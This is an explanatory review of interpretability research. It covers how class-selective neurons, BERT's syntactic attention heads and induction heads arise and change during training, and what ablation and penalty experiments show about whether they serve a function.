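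Researchers have since ablated class-selective neurons, trained networks with far fewer of them, and tracked them across training checkpoints. These three methods have led to different conclusions about how useful the neurons are to the network.

### The selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted a measure from neuroscience. They average a neuron's activation over the test images of each class and then compute

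SI = (μ max − μ rest) / (μ max + μ rest)

where μ max is the highest class average and μ rest is the average over all the other classes. If a neuron averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else, its index is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. A neuron that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds only to cats scores 1. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, a "neuron" here means one filter, with its activation averaged over positions.

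The index ignores how strong the responses are, so a neuron that averages 0.03 on cats and 0.01 elsewhere also scores 0.5. A neuron that averages 2 on each of five animal classes and 0 on each of five vehicle classes separates animals from vehicles well but scores only 0.38. With many classes, the score can instead be too high. A neuron that responds equally to 100 classes out of 1,000, and not at all to the rest, scores 0.82 although it can't tell those 100 apart. Because the formula picks out the highest average, chance differences between classes give even a neuron with random weights a score above zero.

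### What ablation found

Morcos and colleagues tested a small network trained on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet (1,000 classes). They set one neuron at a time to zero and measured how much the loss on test images rose. If recognition depended on selective neurons, removing them should have raised the loss most. On MNIST, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the rise in loss was 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to do less harm. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers. In the later layers, selectivity and harm were unrelated.

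They also found that batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training, made neurons less selective and the network less dependent on any single neuron. They suggested that highly selective neurons may actually harm performance, and called for further work. The ablations alone don't show harm. A negative correlation means removing a selective neuron raises the loss less than removing another neuron does. If the neuron were harmful, removing it should lower the loss.

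An average over all classes can also hide a large effect on one. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to recognise 365 kinds of place, then removed a neuron selective for beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. With 365 equally common classes, a fall of 23 points in one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points. For more than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, removing the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, and removing more selective neurons tended to cause a larger maximum drop in a single class. By Cummins's standard these neurons have a causal-role function, because they help explain how the network recognises particular places.

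Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, ranked the neurons of small fully connected networks by selectivity and removed them cumulatively. When they ranked all layers together, selectivity was a poor guide to importance, as Morcos and colleagues had found. When they ranked each layer separately, removing the more selective neurons generally did more harm. They explain the conflict as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose two first-layer neurons have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them individually lowers accuracy by 4 and 5 points. Two second-layer neurons have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them individually lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. The more selective neuron in each layer matters more, but when all four are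 ranked together, the more selective neurons seem to matter less.

This can't be the whole explanation, since Morcos and colleagues also checked each layer separately and found no positive relation in their convolutional networks. Amjad and colleagues found a weaker relation in networks with batch normalization, which Morcos and colleagues used. Redundancy also makes single ablations misleading. In one layer of a CIFAR-10 network, about 100 of the highest-ranked neurons were enough for full accuracy, yet Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 before the network could no longer classify.

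Two recent studies also find that removing groups of selective neurons affects recognition. In an audio model, *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that silencing 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz affected recognition of those genres more than silencing random neurons did, and improved recognition of country and pop. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports that suppressing the top 10 per cent of face-selective units in a vision encoder impaired face recognition.

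### Penalising selectivity during training

All these experiments remove neurons after the network has been trained with them. In *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (2021), Leavitt and Morcos argue that ablation therefore can't show whether a network benefits from selectivity or needed to learn it. Other neurons can do the removed neurons' job, which hides the network's need for selectivity, and a network trained without selective neurons might have learned another solution.

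They therefore trained networks on the penalised loss L + λS, where S is the selectivity index averaged over the neurons in each layer and then over all layers except the output layer, which has to be selective for the network to classify images. (Their papers use α = −λ instead.) Gradient descent can use this penalty because the index changes smoothly with the weights. With λ = 1, a mean selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss, so training lowers selectivity as long as doing so doesn't raise L by more than it reduces the penalty. Researchers have since applied the same approach to language models.

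Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks from different seeds at each setting. Tiny ImageNet, one of their datasets, is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Network and data | Change in mean selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | 51.57 to 53.60 per cent |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Divided by about 2.5 | None |
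| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Divided by about 20 | Down about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Divided by 5 | Down 0.5 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Divided by 10 | Down about 1 point |

A ResNet50 on Tiny ImageNet also gained more than 1 point of accuracy. When Leavitt and Morcos rewarded selectivity instead, accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell at every strength they tried, down to about 25 per cent at λ = −5.

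Penalizing selectivity in single neurons might only shift it to combinations of neurons. To check, the researchers searched for the weighted combinations with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, but it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. Near the output, the networks may therefore still have relied on class-selective directions that no single neuron represented.

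These results show that the networks could do without most of the selectivity they normally learn, but not that selectivity is a byproduct. Training lowers the loss on the training images, whereas the table reports accuracy on new ones. A structure can lower that loss while making accuracy on new images worse, as memorised solutions do. Leavitt and Morcos end by asking why selectivity emerges at all if networks don't need it.

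### The first epochs

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, including Morcos and Leavitt, tracked class selectivity during training. They trained ResNet-50s, whose layers form four successive modules, on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the training images) and measured selectivity after each epoch. Selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch, beginning within the first few thousand batches of images. It then dropped over the next few epochs and levelled off in the first three modules, but stayed high in the last.

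At different points in training, they removed the neurons of a module one after another, starting with the most selective, and tracked how quickly accuracy fell relative to its starting level. In the first and third modules, this did more harm in the early epochs than later, though the pattern was less clear in the second. Removing neurons in random order did about the same harm throughout training, and in all three modules it did more harm at every epoch than removing the most selective ones first. So even when the most selective neurons were at their most important, they were less important than average ones.

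Ranadive and colleagues found stronger evidence by penalising selectivity in the first three modules with λ = 20. Applying the penalty from epoch 0 made training and validation accuracy significantly worse than in normal training. When the penalty began at epoch 5, after selectivity had peaked, the network did almost as well as an unpenalised one. Starting at any epoch from 1 to 4 was nearly harmless too, so the sensitive period seems to be the first epoch. Two smaller networks, ResNet18 and ResNet34, also did worse with the penalty from epoch 0 than from epoch 5.

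Leavitt and Morcos, by contrast, had penalised selectivity throughout training and sometimes improved accuracy. The strength of the penalty probably explains most of the difference. Their ResNet18 gained accuracy for λ between 0.1 and 2.5. Ranadive and colleagues found little effect at λ = 1, and clear harm from early suppression only at λ = 5 and above. Networks seem to tolerate a moderate reduction in selectivity from the start of training, but not near-total suppression.

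Such a strong penalty may also disturb learning in other ways. After the peak, selectivity in the first three modules settles at roughly 0.3 on average, where a penalty with λ = 20 adds about 6 to the loss. A network that gives all 1,000 classes equal probability has a classification loss of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, so early in training the penalty can be nearly as large as the classification loss. The runs with later starting dates partly control for this, because an equally strong penalty did little harm when it began at epoch 1 or later. But the first epoch may be sensitive to disturbances in general. Ranadive and colleagues cite work by Achille and colleagues, who corrupted the data labels early in training and permanently damaged the network's performance.

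Ranadive and colleagues did not penalize an unrelated property for comparison. The closest they came was rewarding selectivity early in training, and those networks also performed worse. They infer that networks learn roughly the right amount of selectivity on their own, but the same result would follow if any strong intervention in the first epoch hurt performance.

The harm was also reversible. A network penalized for only the first four epochs caught up by about epoch 20, while one penalized from the start without a break hadn't recovered after 60 epochs. So a network can recover from missing the early peak, but it can apparently do without selectivity only after it has had one epoch of ordinary training.

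### Are the remaining neurons vestiges?

Ranadive and colleagues call the class-selective neurons in the early and middle layers of a trained network a vestige of early training. The timing supports this, since suppressing selectivity does harm while selectivity is at its peak but has little effect later. The ablation evidence is weaker, because the harm from ablating these neurons shrinks over training but doesn't disappear, and Zhou and colleagues found that single neurons in a finished network can matter a great deal to particular classes.

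It is also unclear what has survived, because the measurements track the average selectivity of each module, not individual neurons. In the networks that Leavitt and Morcos studied, nearly every neuron changed its preferred class at least once during training. If the same is true of the ResNet-50s, a neuron that prefers cats at the end of training may have preferred something else when selectivity peaked. "Vestige" would then describe a module's level of selectivity better than any particular cat neuron.

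The label doesn't fit the last module at all, because removing the most selective neurons there did more harm than removing random ones throughout training, as one would expect so close to the output. Selectivity in late layers can also grow towards the end of training. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that in one late layer of a network trained on CIFAR-100, the share of silent neurons jumped from 20 to 56 per cent late in training. Across the paper's four datasets, most silent neurons were silent for some classes and active for others.

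*IRIS* (2026) tracked another kind of selective neuron, which responds to edges at a particular angle, through the training of a large vision transformer. Early and middle layers acquired more of these neurons than an untrained network has, while deep layers gradually lost theirs. According to Amjad and colleagues, an earlier study by Ukita found that ablating such neurons in shallow layers harmed accuracy more than ablating unselective ones. The evidence that training produced these neurons because they are useful is therefore stronger than the evidence for cat neurons in the same layers.

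### Why early selectivity might help

Ranadive and colleagues offer only a hypothesis for why the early peak helps. In the first epochs, the first and last modules represent images very similarly, and this similarity then drops. They take the early similarity as a sign that the network is still close to linear, so that its layers act almost like a single layer. A ResNet also has skip connections, which carry activations past some layers unchanged. Class-selective neurons in early layers could therefore pass a rough prediction almost directly to the output, until the later layers learned to produce a better one. This would explain both the peak and its decline, but similarity between layers is only indirect evidence of such a shortcut.

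The early neurons may also select for something broader than a single class. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) found that classifiers first learn to separate large groups of related classes, and reach nearly their best accuracy on these groups in the early epochs. The study didn't measure selective neurons, but some of the early peak could come from neurons that pick out broad groups such as animals. A neuron that responds equally to 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and not to the rest, still has an index of 0.82. Repeating the measurement with groups in place of classes would test this explanation.

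Suppressing selectivity and rewarding it both made the networks predict a few classes far too often during the first epochs. This may be a sign of disturbed learning more than evidence of what selective neurons contribute.

### Are selective neurons harmful?

Later summaries sometimes claim more than the experiments showed. Leavitt and Morcos describe the 2018 study by Morcos and colleagues as finding that a network's generalization is uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the selectivity of its neurons. But the study reported correlations between a neuron's selectivity and the damage done by removing it, which compares neurons within one network.

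In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Naomi Saphra says that when researchers prevent a model from developing highly selective neurons, "its performance actually improves". The two ResNets trained on Tiny ImageNet did improve, although at the best setting the penalty reduced selectivity by only about a third. The CIFAR-10 networks at best did as well as they had without the penalty, and the ResNet-50 that Ranadive and colleagues penalised heavily from the start didn't improve either. Saphra adds, more cautiously, that selectivity might be vestigial and might even hold the model back.

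Whether selectivity is harmful also depends on the test. Ranadive and colleagues cite a follow-up in which Leavitt and Morcos found that networks with less selectivity coped better with naturally degraded images but were more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause mistakes.

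## Attention heads that track syntax in BERT

BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, is trained to predict hidden tokens, about 15 per cent of those in a text, from the words on both sides. The training text has no grammatical labels, yet some of BERT's attention heads link words much as a grammarian would, which suggested that BERT handles grammar through them. Researchers later tested this by penalising the attention pattern during training, as others had done with class-selective neurons. Unlike in those earlier experiments, the network did clearly worse without the structure.

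### Scoring a head against a grammar

In dependency grammar, every word in a sentence except one has a parent. In "the bird builds ugly nests", the parent of "ugly" is "nests", and the parent of both "bird" (the subject) and "nests" (the direct object) is "builds". Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, tested whether attention follows these links. For each of BERT's 144 heads, they predicted a word's parent by choosing either the other word it attends to most or the other word that attends to it most, depending on the direction being tested. They compared these predictions with linguists' annotations of newspaper sentences. Because many parents are in a predictable position relative to the word, they also scored the best fixed rule, such as "always choose the next word".

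| Relation | Best head (per cent correct) | Best fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Article or other determiner to noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object to verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Subject to verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Some heads are very good at one relation, but none is good at grammar in general. To measure what the heads capture together, Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier on all the attention weights plus standard word vectors. It found the right parent for 77 per cent of words. The score was only 30 per cent with attention from a BERT whose weights were random except for its trained embeddings, so the result isn't an artefact of the method. But a classifier that used only word vectors and the distance between words reached 58 per cent, which means that much of the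 score doesn't require attention.

Clark and colleagues describe this syntax as a by-product of BERT's training, meaning that BERT learned it without being trained to parse sentences. The heads could still have a selected function if following grammatical links helps BERT predict hidden words.

Causal evidence came from translation models. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, attached a gate to each of the 48 heads that read the source sentence, then continued training with a penalty on open gates. In one English-Russian model, closing 38 gates lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points. The last heads removed mostly tracked neighbouring words or grammatical relations.

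### Side effects and entangled leftovers

In the essay *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Naomi Saphra argues that such evidence is weaker than it looks. The tawny-flanked prinia, an African bird, lays eggs whose markings differ from one female to the next. European scientists assumed the markings were camouflage, but the naturalist Charles Swynnerton suggested that they help a prinia tell its own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, a parasite that lays in prinia nests. Later evidence supported him. The parasites' favourite hosts lay eggs with more individual markings than other birds' eggs have, and host species that spread to islands without parasites gradually lose the intricate markings on their eggs.

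Saphra thinks interpretability researchers, like the early scientists, often see a pattern and supply a plausible purpose for it. Syntactic heads might be a side effect of training that the finished network doesn't need.

Ablation may also fail to show whether a head is functional. Suppose syntactic heads help early in training and the network then develops something better. By then, other parts may have adjusted to the old heads' output. If a leftover head adds 3 to some activation and a later neuron has learned to subtract 3, the two cancel out. Removing only the head leaves the activation wrong by 3, and the loss may rise sharply. A researcher would conclude that the head was important, even though the network would work just as well with both removed. Voita and colleagues partly avoid this problem because the part of the network containing the heads could adapt as the gates closed.

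Ablation can also miss a structure that the network needed only during training, to reach its final solution. Saphra compares such a structure to webbing that evolves for gliding before an animal has wings.

Saphra found further reason for doubt in a comparison of 25 BERT models trained from different seeds. The models whose heads tracked grammar better did not have a lower loss and were no better at grammar. She notes that the models may not have varied enough in syntactic attention to show an effect.

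### A jump at 20,000 steps

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues therefore studied training itself in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023). They trained the standard-size BERT from three seeds on Wikipedia and a collection of books. They analysed checkpoints up to 300,000 steps, because some runs became numerically unstable after that.

At each checkpoint, they picked the best head for every grammatical relation and counted how many parents these heads found. They call the specialization of heads Syntactic Attention Structure. To test grammatical ability separately, they used BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher score, so guessing would get 50 per cent of pairs right.

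The loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Syntactic attention shot up at the start of this period and then levelled off. BLiMP accuracy jumped just afterwards, while the loss was still falling. Chen and colleagues located each jump at the time t that maximizes

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

where f is the score and Δ a fixed number of steps. This is the point where the curve bends upwards most sharply. The jumps remained when they replaced right-or-wrong scores with continuous ones, and when they measured progress by how far the weights had moved instead of by steps.

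We would expect this order if grammatical ability depended on syntactic attention. But something else could have produced both, so Chen and colleagues intervened.

### Training with less syntactic attention, and with more

They added a penalty to the loss, as Leavitt and Morcos had done for selectivity:

λ Σ γ(i, j)

The sum runs over every pair of grammatically linked words i and j. The quantity γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight that any head assigns from i to j, plus the largest from j to i. If those weights are 0.8 and 0.5, the pair adds 1.3λ. Because γ uses the maximum over all heads, the network cannot avoid the penalty by moving a link to another head. The term suppresses syntactic attention when λ is positive and rewards it when λ is negative.

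The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 and 300,000 steps. Before testing each model, the researchers trained it further on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks.

| Syntactic attention | Loss | BLiMP (per cent) | GLUE (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 1.77, then 1.55 | 74, then 75 | 74, then 74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02, then 1.76 | 67, then 62 | 69, then 73 |
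| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75, then 1.55 | 75, then 76 | 74, then 75 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39, then 2.17 | 74, then 77 | 59, then 63 |

Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training prevented the jumps in both syntactic attention and BLiMP accuracy, and the loss stayed more than 0.2 higher. The network could not fully make up for the missing structure, even though it trained without it from the start. This is much stronger evidence of a selected function than exists for class-selective neurons.

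The penalty seems to have harmed BERT's grammar specifically, rather than just making the model worse at everything. After 300,000 steps, the suppressed models had almost the same loss as normal models after 100,000 steps (1.76 and 1.77), but their BLiMP accuracy was 62 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the normal models. The models rewarded for syntactic attention had the highest loss, yet they handled grammar as well as normal models. The exact size of the accuracy gap is uncertain, because there were three seeds and standard errors of up to 5 points. Suppressed models also did better than chance, so they handled some grammar in other ways.

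Rewarding the structure showed that more syntactic attention isn't always better. Suppressing it also had an early benefit. The suppressed models' loss dropped sharply at around 6,000 steps, earlier than in normal training, and for a while they were ahead of the normally trained models. Chen and colleagues infer that the suppressed models had learned an alternative strategy, which relies more on distant words. These models first became better at predicting a hidden word from long stretches of text, and only later from short ones. The researchers conclude that learning either syntactic attention or the alternative strategy makes it harder to learn the other.

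When the penalty was lifted after 3,000 steps, syntactic attention appeared sooner than usual and rose more sharply. When the penalty was kept much longer, the sharp rise never happened. The worst time to lift the penalty was around 6,000 steps, in the middle of the switch to the alternative strategy.

The benefit of brief suppression was small, a loss of 1.75 against 1.77, and it had gone by 300,000 steps. Chen and colleagues chose 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest loss at 100,000, which probably exaggerates the gain at that point. In normal training, hardly any syntactic attention has formed by step 3,000, so the brief penalty must have helped by changing whatever the heads were doing before the mature structure formed, rather than by removing that structure.

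### What else the penalty may have damaged

The penalty applies to attention between grammatically related words, but many of these words are also adjacent. In "ugly nests", a head that always puts most of its attention on the previous word will attend from "nests" to "ugly" and incur the penalty, even though it responds only to position. Clark and colleagues found four heads in BERT that put over half of their attention on the previous token, and five that did the same for the next token.

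Syntactic heads are often also local, meaning that they attend to nearby words. In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) classified a head as syntactic or local if it gave the relevant words at least about three times the average attention. In BERTs fine-tuned on four tasks, between 42 and 89 per cent of syntactic heads were also local, with a mean of 71 per cent. The suppressed models that Chen and colleagues trained attended less to nearby words. This could directly hurt their grammatical judgements, since many of these depend on word order.

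Chen and colleagues acknowledge that something closely associated with syntactic attention may be the true cause. They reply that their penalty is narrowly targeted, and that the jump in grammatical performance always followed the jump in syntactic attention, even when they shifted its timing. This makes an unrelated cause unlikely, but the penalty would probably also change how much the model attends to neighbouring words. A better control would penalize attention between words that are equally far apart but have no grammatical link. If BLiMP accuracy fell just as much, syntax would not be the explanation. Chen and colleagues report no such run. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite the study as showing that internal syntactic structure triggers the learning of grammatical rules, which is reasonable only if "syntactic structure" includes its close associates.

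It is also unclear how much a finished model still depends on these heads. Chen and colleagues lifted their penalty at various times but did not report switching it on late, as Ranadive and colleagues did for selectivity. The experiments by Chen and colleagues therefore show what BERT needs to learn grammar, but not whether it later stops using part of that structure. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) reports interventions on heads that link subjects and verbs, with other heads as a comparison, and finds that syntactic information remains available by other routes when the subject-verb heads are disrupted. In *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026), layers of ordinary neurons accounted for 65 per cent of the measured causal contribution to syntactic transformations, and attention for 35 per cent. A head that tracks subjects may thus be only one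 of several parts that a model uses to make verbs agree, though neither result shows that syntactic heads are vestigial.

### Heads that predict a rule without carrying it out

Researchers may also be able to infer which rule a network has learned from an attention pattern that plays no part in applying the rule. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of parentheses. In the training data, acceptable strings had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and were properly nested, while unacceptable strings had unequal numbers, so a network could succeed either by counting or by checking the nesting. Its judgment of strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers but bad nesting, shows which rule it learned.

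In some networks, heads distinguished the positions where closing parentheses had so far outnumbered opening ones, which breaks the nesting rule. Li and colleagues looked for these heads using only familiar strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head mostly rejected badly nested strings, but this search missed about a third of the networks that mostly rejected them.

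The training settings were sometimes a better predictor than the heads. Given one network that had learned nesting and one that hadn't, the presence of a head ranked them correctly with a probability of 0.85, compared with 0.95 for the training settings alone. But for combinations of depth and weight decay that the predictor had not seen, the probability for the settings fell to 0.54, almost chance, while the probability for the heads was 0.73.

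Li and colleagues then replaced the attention in every head with equal attention to all earlier tokens. Networks with heads that consistently picked out the violations in unfamiliar strings became worse at rejecting bad nesting. Other networks had what the researchers call sign-matching heads, which attend to violations only if closing parentheses still outnumber opening ones at the end. These networks became better at rejecting bad nesting. Sign-matching heads were therefore correlated with the nesting rule across networks but interfered with it within each network. However, this reversal depends on classifying the heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings. When the researchers classified them on familiar strings, ablation tended to make both groups worse.

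They also studied 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. To form a question from "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model has to move "does", although "doesn't" comes first. Models with a head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary were more likely to get this right, but ablating these heads changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. In BERT, by contrast, syntactic attention did not correlate with grammatical ability across seeds, but suppressing it during training did harm.

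Li and colleagues doubt that sign-matching heads are vestiges, because the heads were more common in networks trained with weight decay, which tends to remove vestiges. They suggest that the heads are side effects of learning to check nesting, or that they work properly on familiar strings but malfunction on new ones.

They did find a likely vestige elsewhere. Of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay, 18 accepted an unfamiliar string whenever it began with an opening parenthesis. The same networks were at least 99 per cent accurate on familiar strings, where this rule would fail for half of the unacceptable examples. Many other one-layer networks seemed to use the rule for a time during training, but none trained with weight decay still used it at the end. Li and colleagues think the 18 networks kept an early circuit and learned to suppress it only on the kinds of string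 they had been trained on.

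## Induction heads and how their role changes during training

Induction heads are the attention heads that do the copying in the induction circuit. They form early in training, just as models become much better at using earlier text to predict what comes next, so researchers took them to be the main source of that ability. Later studies followed the heads through the rest of training and found that some stop copying, others start, and others become part of a different mechanism.

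### How two heads complete a pattern

Suppose a model reads "Mrs Dursley smiled and Mrs" and has to predict the next word. "Dursley" is a sensible guess, because it followed "Mrs" last time. If each word is one token, the induction circuit arrives at this guess in two steps:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from every token to the one before it and copies what it finds there. The residual stream at "Dursley" now also records that "Mrs" came before it.
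2. In a later layer, the induction head attends from the final "Mrs" to a position with the record "preceded by Mrs". That position is "Dursley", and the head raises the score of "Dursley" as the next token.

The second head needs the first head's output, so the circuit requires two layers. The circuit works for any pair of tokens, including pairs the model has never seen together. It can also mislead the model. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports that once the heads had formed, a model got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in the opening of a Harry Potter book, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

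The usual test for induction heads is a sequence of s random tokens followed by the same tokens again. The prefix-matching score is the average, over the tokens of the second copy, of

A(s + i → i + 1)

where A is the attention weight from token i of the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. A head that always puts 0.9 of its attention in the right place scores 0.9. Olsson and colleagues also require the head to raise the score of the token it attends to, which the prefix-matching score doesn't measure.

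In a small enough setting, training clearly produces this circuit because it lowers the loss. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a simplified two-layer transformer to look up an item's label in a list. They proved that, under idealised conditions, training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways. Only three of these changes grew large in practice, and together they make up an induction circuit. When the researchers allowed only these three changes, the loss fell in almost the same way, and slightly sooner. However, this model could find the answer only in the list, whereas a language model has many other ways to lower its loss.

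### The original case

"In-context learning" has two meanings. It often means few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:". Olsson and colleagues instead measured how much easier prediction becomes further into a text:

L₅₀ − L₅₀₀

Here L₅₀ and L₅₀₀ are the average losses on the 50th and 500th tokens. The original paper subtracted them in the other order. Later researchers call this quantity the token-loss difference.

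"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" analysed 34 transformers during training, measuring how much lower each model's loss was at the 500th token of the context than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the overall loss briefly fell faster. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed none of these changes.

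The two changes might still have had a common cause. For example, the models may have been learning to combine layers in general, which would help with many things besides induction. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture. An attention head normally compares the current token with a "key" computed from each earlier token. In the altered models, the key at position j became a mixture:

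new keyⱼ = a · keyⱼ + (1 − a) · keyⱼ₋₁

Each head learned its own value of a, between 0 and 1. Every key could now carry information about the preceding token, so the circuit no longer needed a previous-token head. One-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. This is better evidence than the timing alone, because making induction easier also changed whether and when models acquired in-context learning.

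Ablation provided the strongest evidence, but only for small models. In small models without neuron layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The researchers had no ablations for their largest models and described the evidence there as correlational. In a 40-layer model, they found heads that passed the random-token test and also did more abstract things. One attended from words in a German sentence to matching words in its English and French versions. Another sorted lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", placing about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the right category.

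### Training without a reward for copying

The experiments on class-selective neurons and BERT's syntactic heads penalised the structure itself. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, instead removed the benefit that induction heads supposedly provide. They trained a billion-parameter language model but left out of the loss every token that completed a pair of tokens already seen in the text. In "Mrs Dursley smiled and Mrs Dursley", the second "Dursley" would not count. This excluded 31.7 per cent of the training tokens.

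After 5,000 steps, an ordinary model continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.7 per cent of the time, while the altered model did so 13.3 per cent of the time. A control model, trained with the same number of tokens left out at random, scored 93.5 per cent. The penalty experiments lacked this kind of control. Over the whole of training, 12 of the ordinary model's 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with one in the altered model. Predicting repeated text therefore seems to be the selected function of most induction heads.

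The altered model could still learn from few-shot examples. On 34 tasks that call for an answer not given in the prompt, it averaged 19.5 per cent and the ordinary model 20.6 per cent. Some prompts happened to contain the right answer as the answer to another example. With those excluded, the altered model did better, scoring 22.1 per cent against 15.1. The token-loss difference jumped only in the ordinary model, and the jump disappeared when Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that copying could not predict. Most of the improvement that Olsson and colleagues had measured was probably copying.

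The altered loss also penalizes copying, in addition to removing the reward for it. When "Mrs" appears again, the loss counts the next token only if it isn't "Dursley", so copying becomes a mistake. This may be why six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the altered model lowered the score of the token they attended to, compared with two in the ordinary model.

As in the example with two weights, random starting values also help determine which heads later look important for induction. Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer containing previous-token heads from a partly trained model and inserted it into the same model before training. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads in later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The three heads that scored highest were also among the top five at the end of ordinary training.

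### When in-context learning fades

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that few-shot learning can appear and then fade. They trained 12-layer transformers to label an image of a handwritten character after being given eight labelled examples. Three of the examples showed the same character as the image to be labelled, so a network could copy the label from them. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so a network could memorise it instead. To tell these strategies apart, the researchers tested the networks with labels of 0 and 1 assigned at random, so the networks could find the correct label only in the examples.

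Accuracy on this test rose well above chance and later fell again, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the decline appeared. Most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps. A moderate penalty on large weights kept in-context learning from fading for as long as the researchers trained. Without the penalty, memorisation replaced a general solution, the reverse of grokking.

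None of these networks was a language model. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tested Pythia models on four simple language tasks throughout training on 300 billion tokens and found that the models generally did not get worse at a task once they had learned it. Those tasks did not require learning new labels from examples, so this result doesn't conflict with the earlier one.

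Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the decline in two-layer networks with eight heads per layer and only two labelled examples in each sequence. The strategy that replaced copying used both memory and the labels in the sequence. Suppose the examples have labels 24 and 25, and the network has memorised that the query character goes with 24. The network attends to the 24 in the sequence and copies it, even if that label is next to a different character. If neither label in the sequence is correct, the network does little better than guessing.

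In both strategies, the second-layer heads attend to a label and copy it to the output. The first-layer heads changed, from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. Singh and colleagues showed this by combining weights from different checkpoints. When they put the final second layer into earlier networks, those networks behaved much as before, except at the very start of training. When they froze the first layer at some point in training, the network's behaviour hardly changed from then on.

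The second-layer heads may never have had just one original use. They look co-opted because they formed in a circuit that copied from examples and later served one that relies on memory, but the later strategy may also have helped to build them. Networks that could succeed only by copying from the examples learned very slowly on their own, but quickly when given a second layer from the end of a normal training run. A second layer from a network that had never been able to use in-context learning also worked, but only if it was taken between about 10 and 32 million sequences into that network's training.

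Singh and colleagues capture this mixture of competition and cooperation in a small mathematical model. In simplified notation, its loss is

L = (E copy + μ) × E memory + αC

The two E terms measure how incomplete each strategy is. Both depend on some of the same quantities, which represent the second layer that the strategies share. C is large when the parts specific to each strategy are both present, and α sets how strongly they compete. Even if copying becomes perfect and E copy is 0, the loss still equals μ × E memory plus the competition term. Gradient descent therefore keeps building the memory strategy, which is slower to learn, and the competition term then drives copying out.

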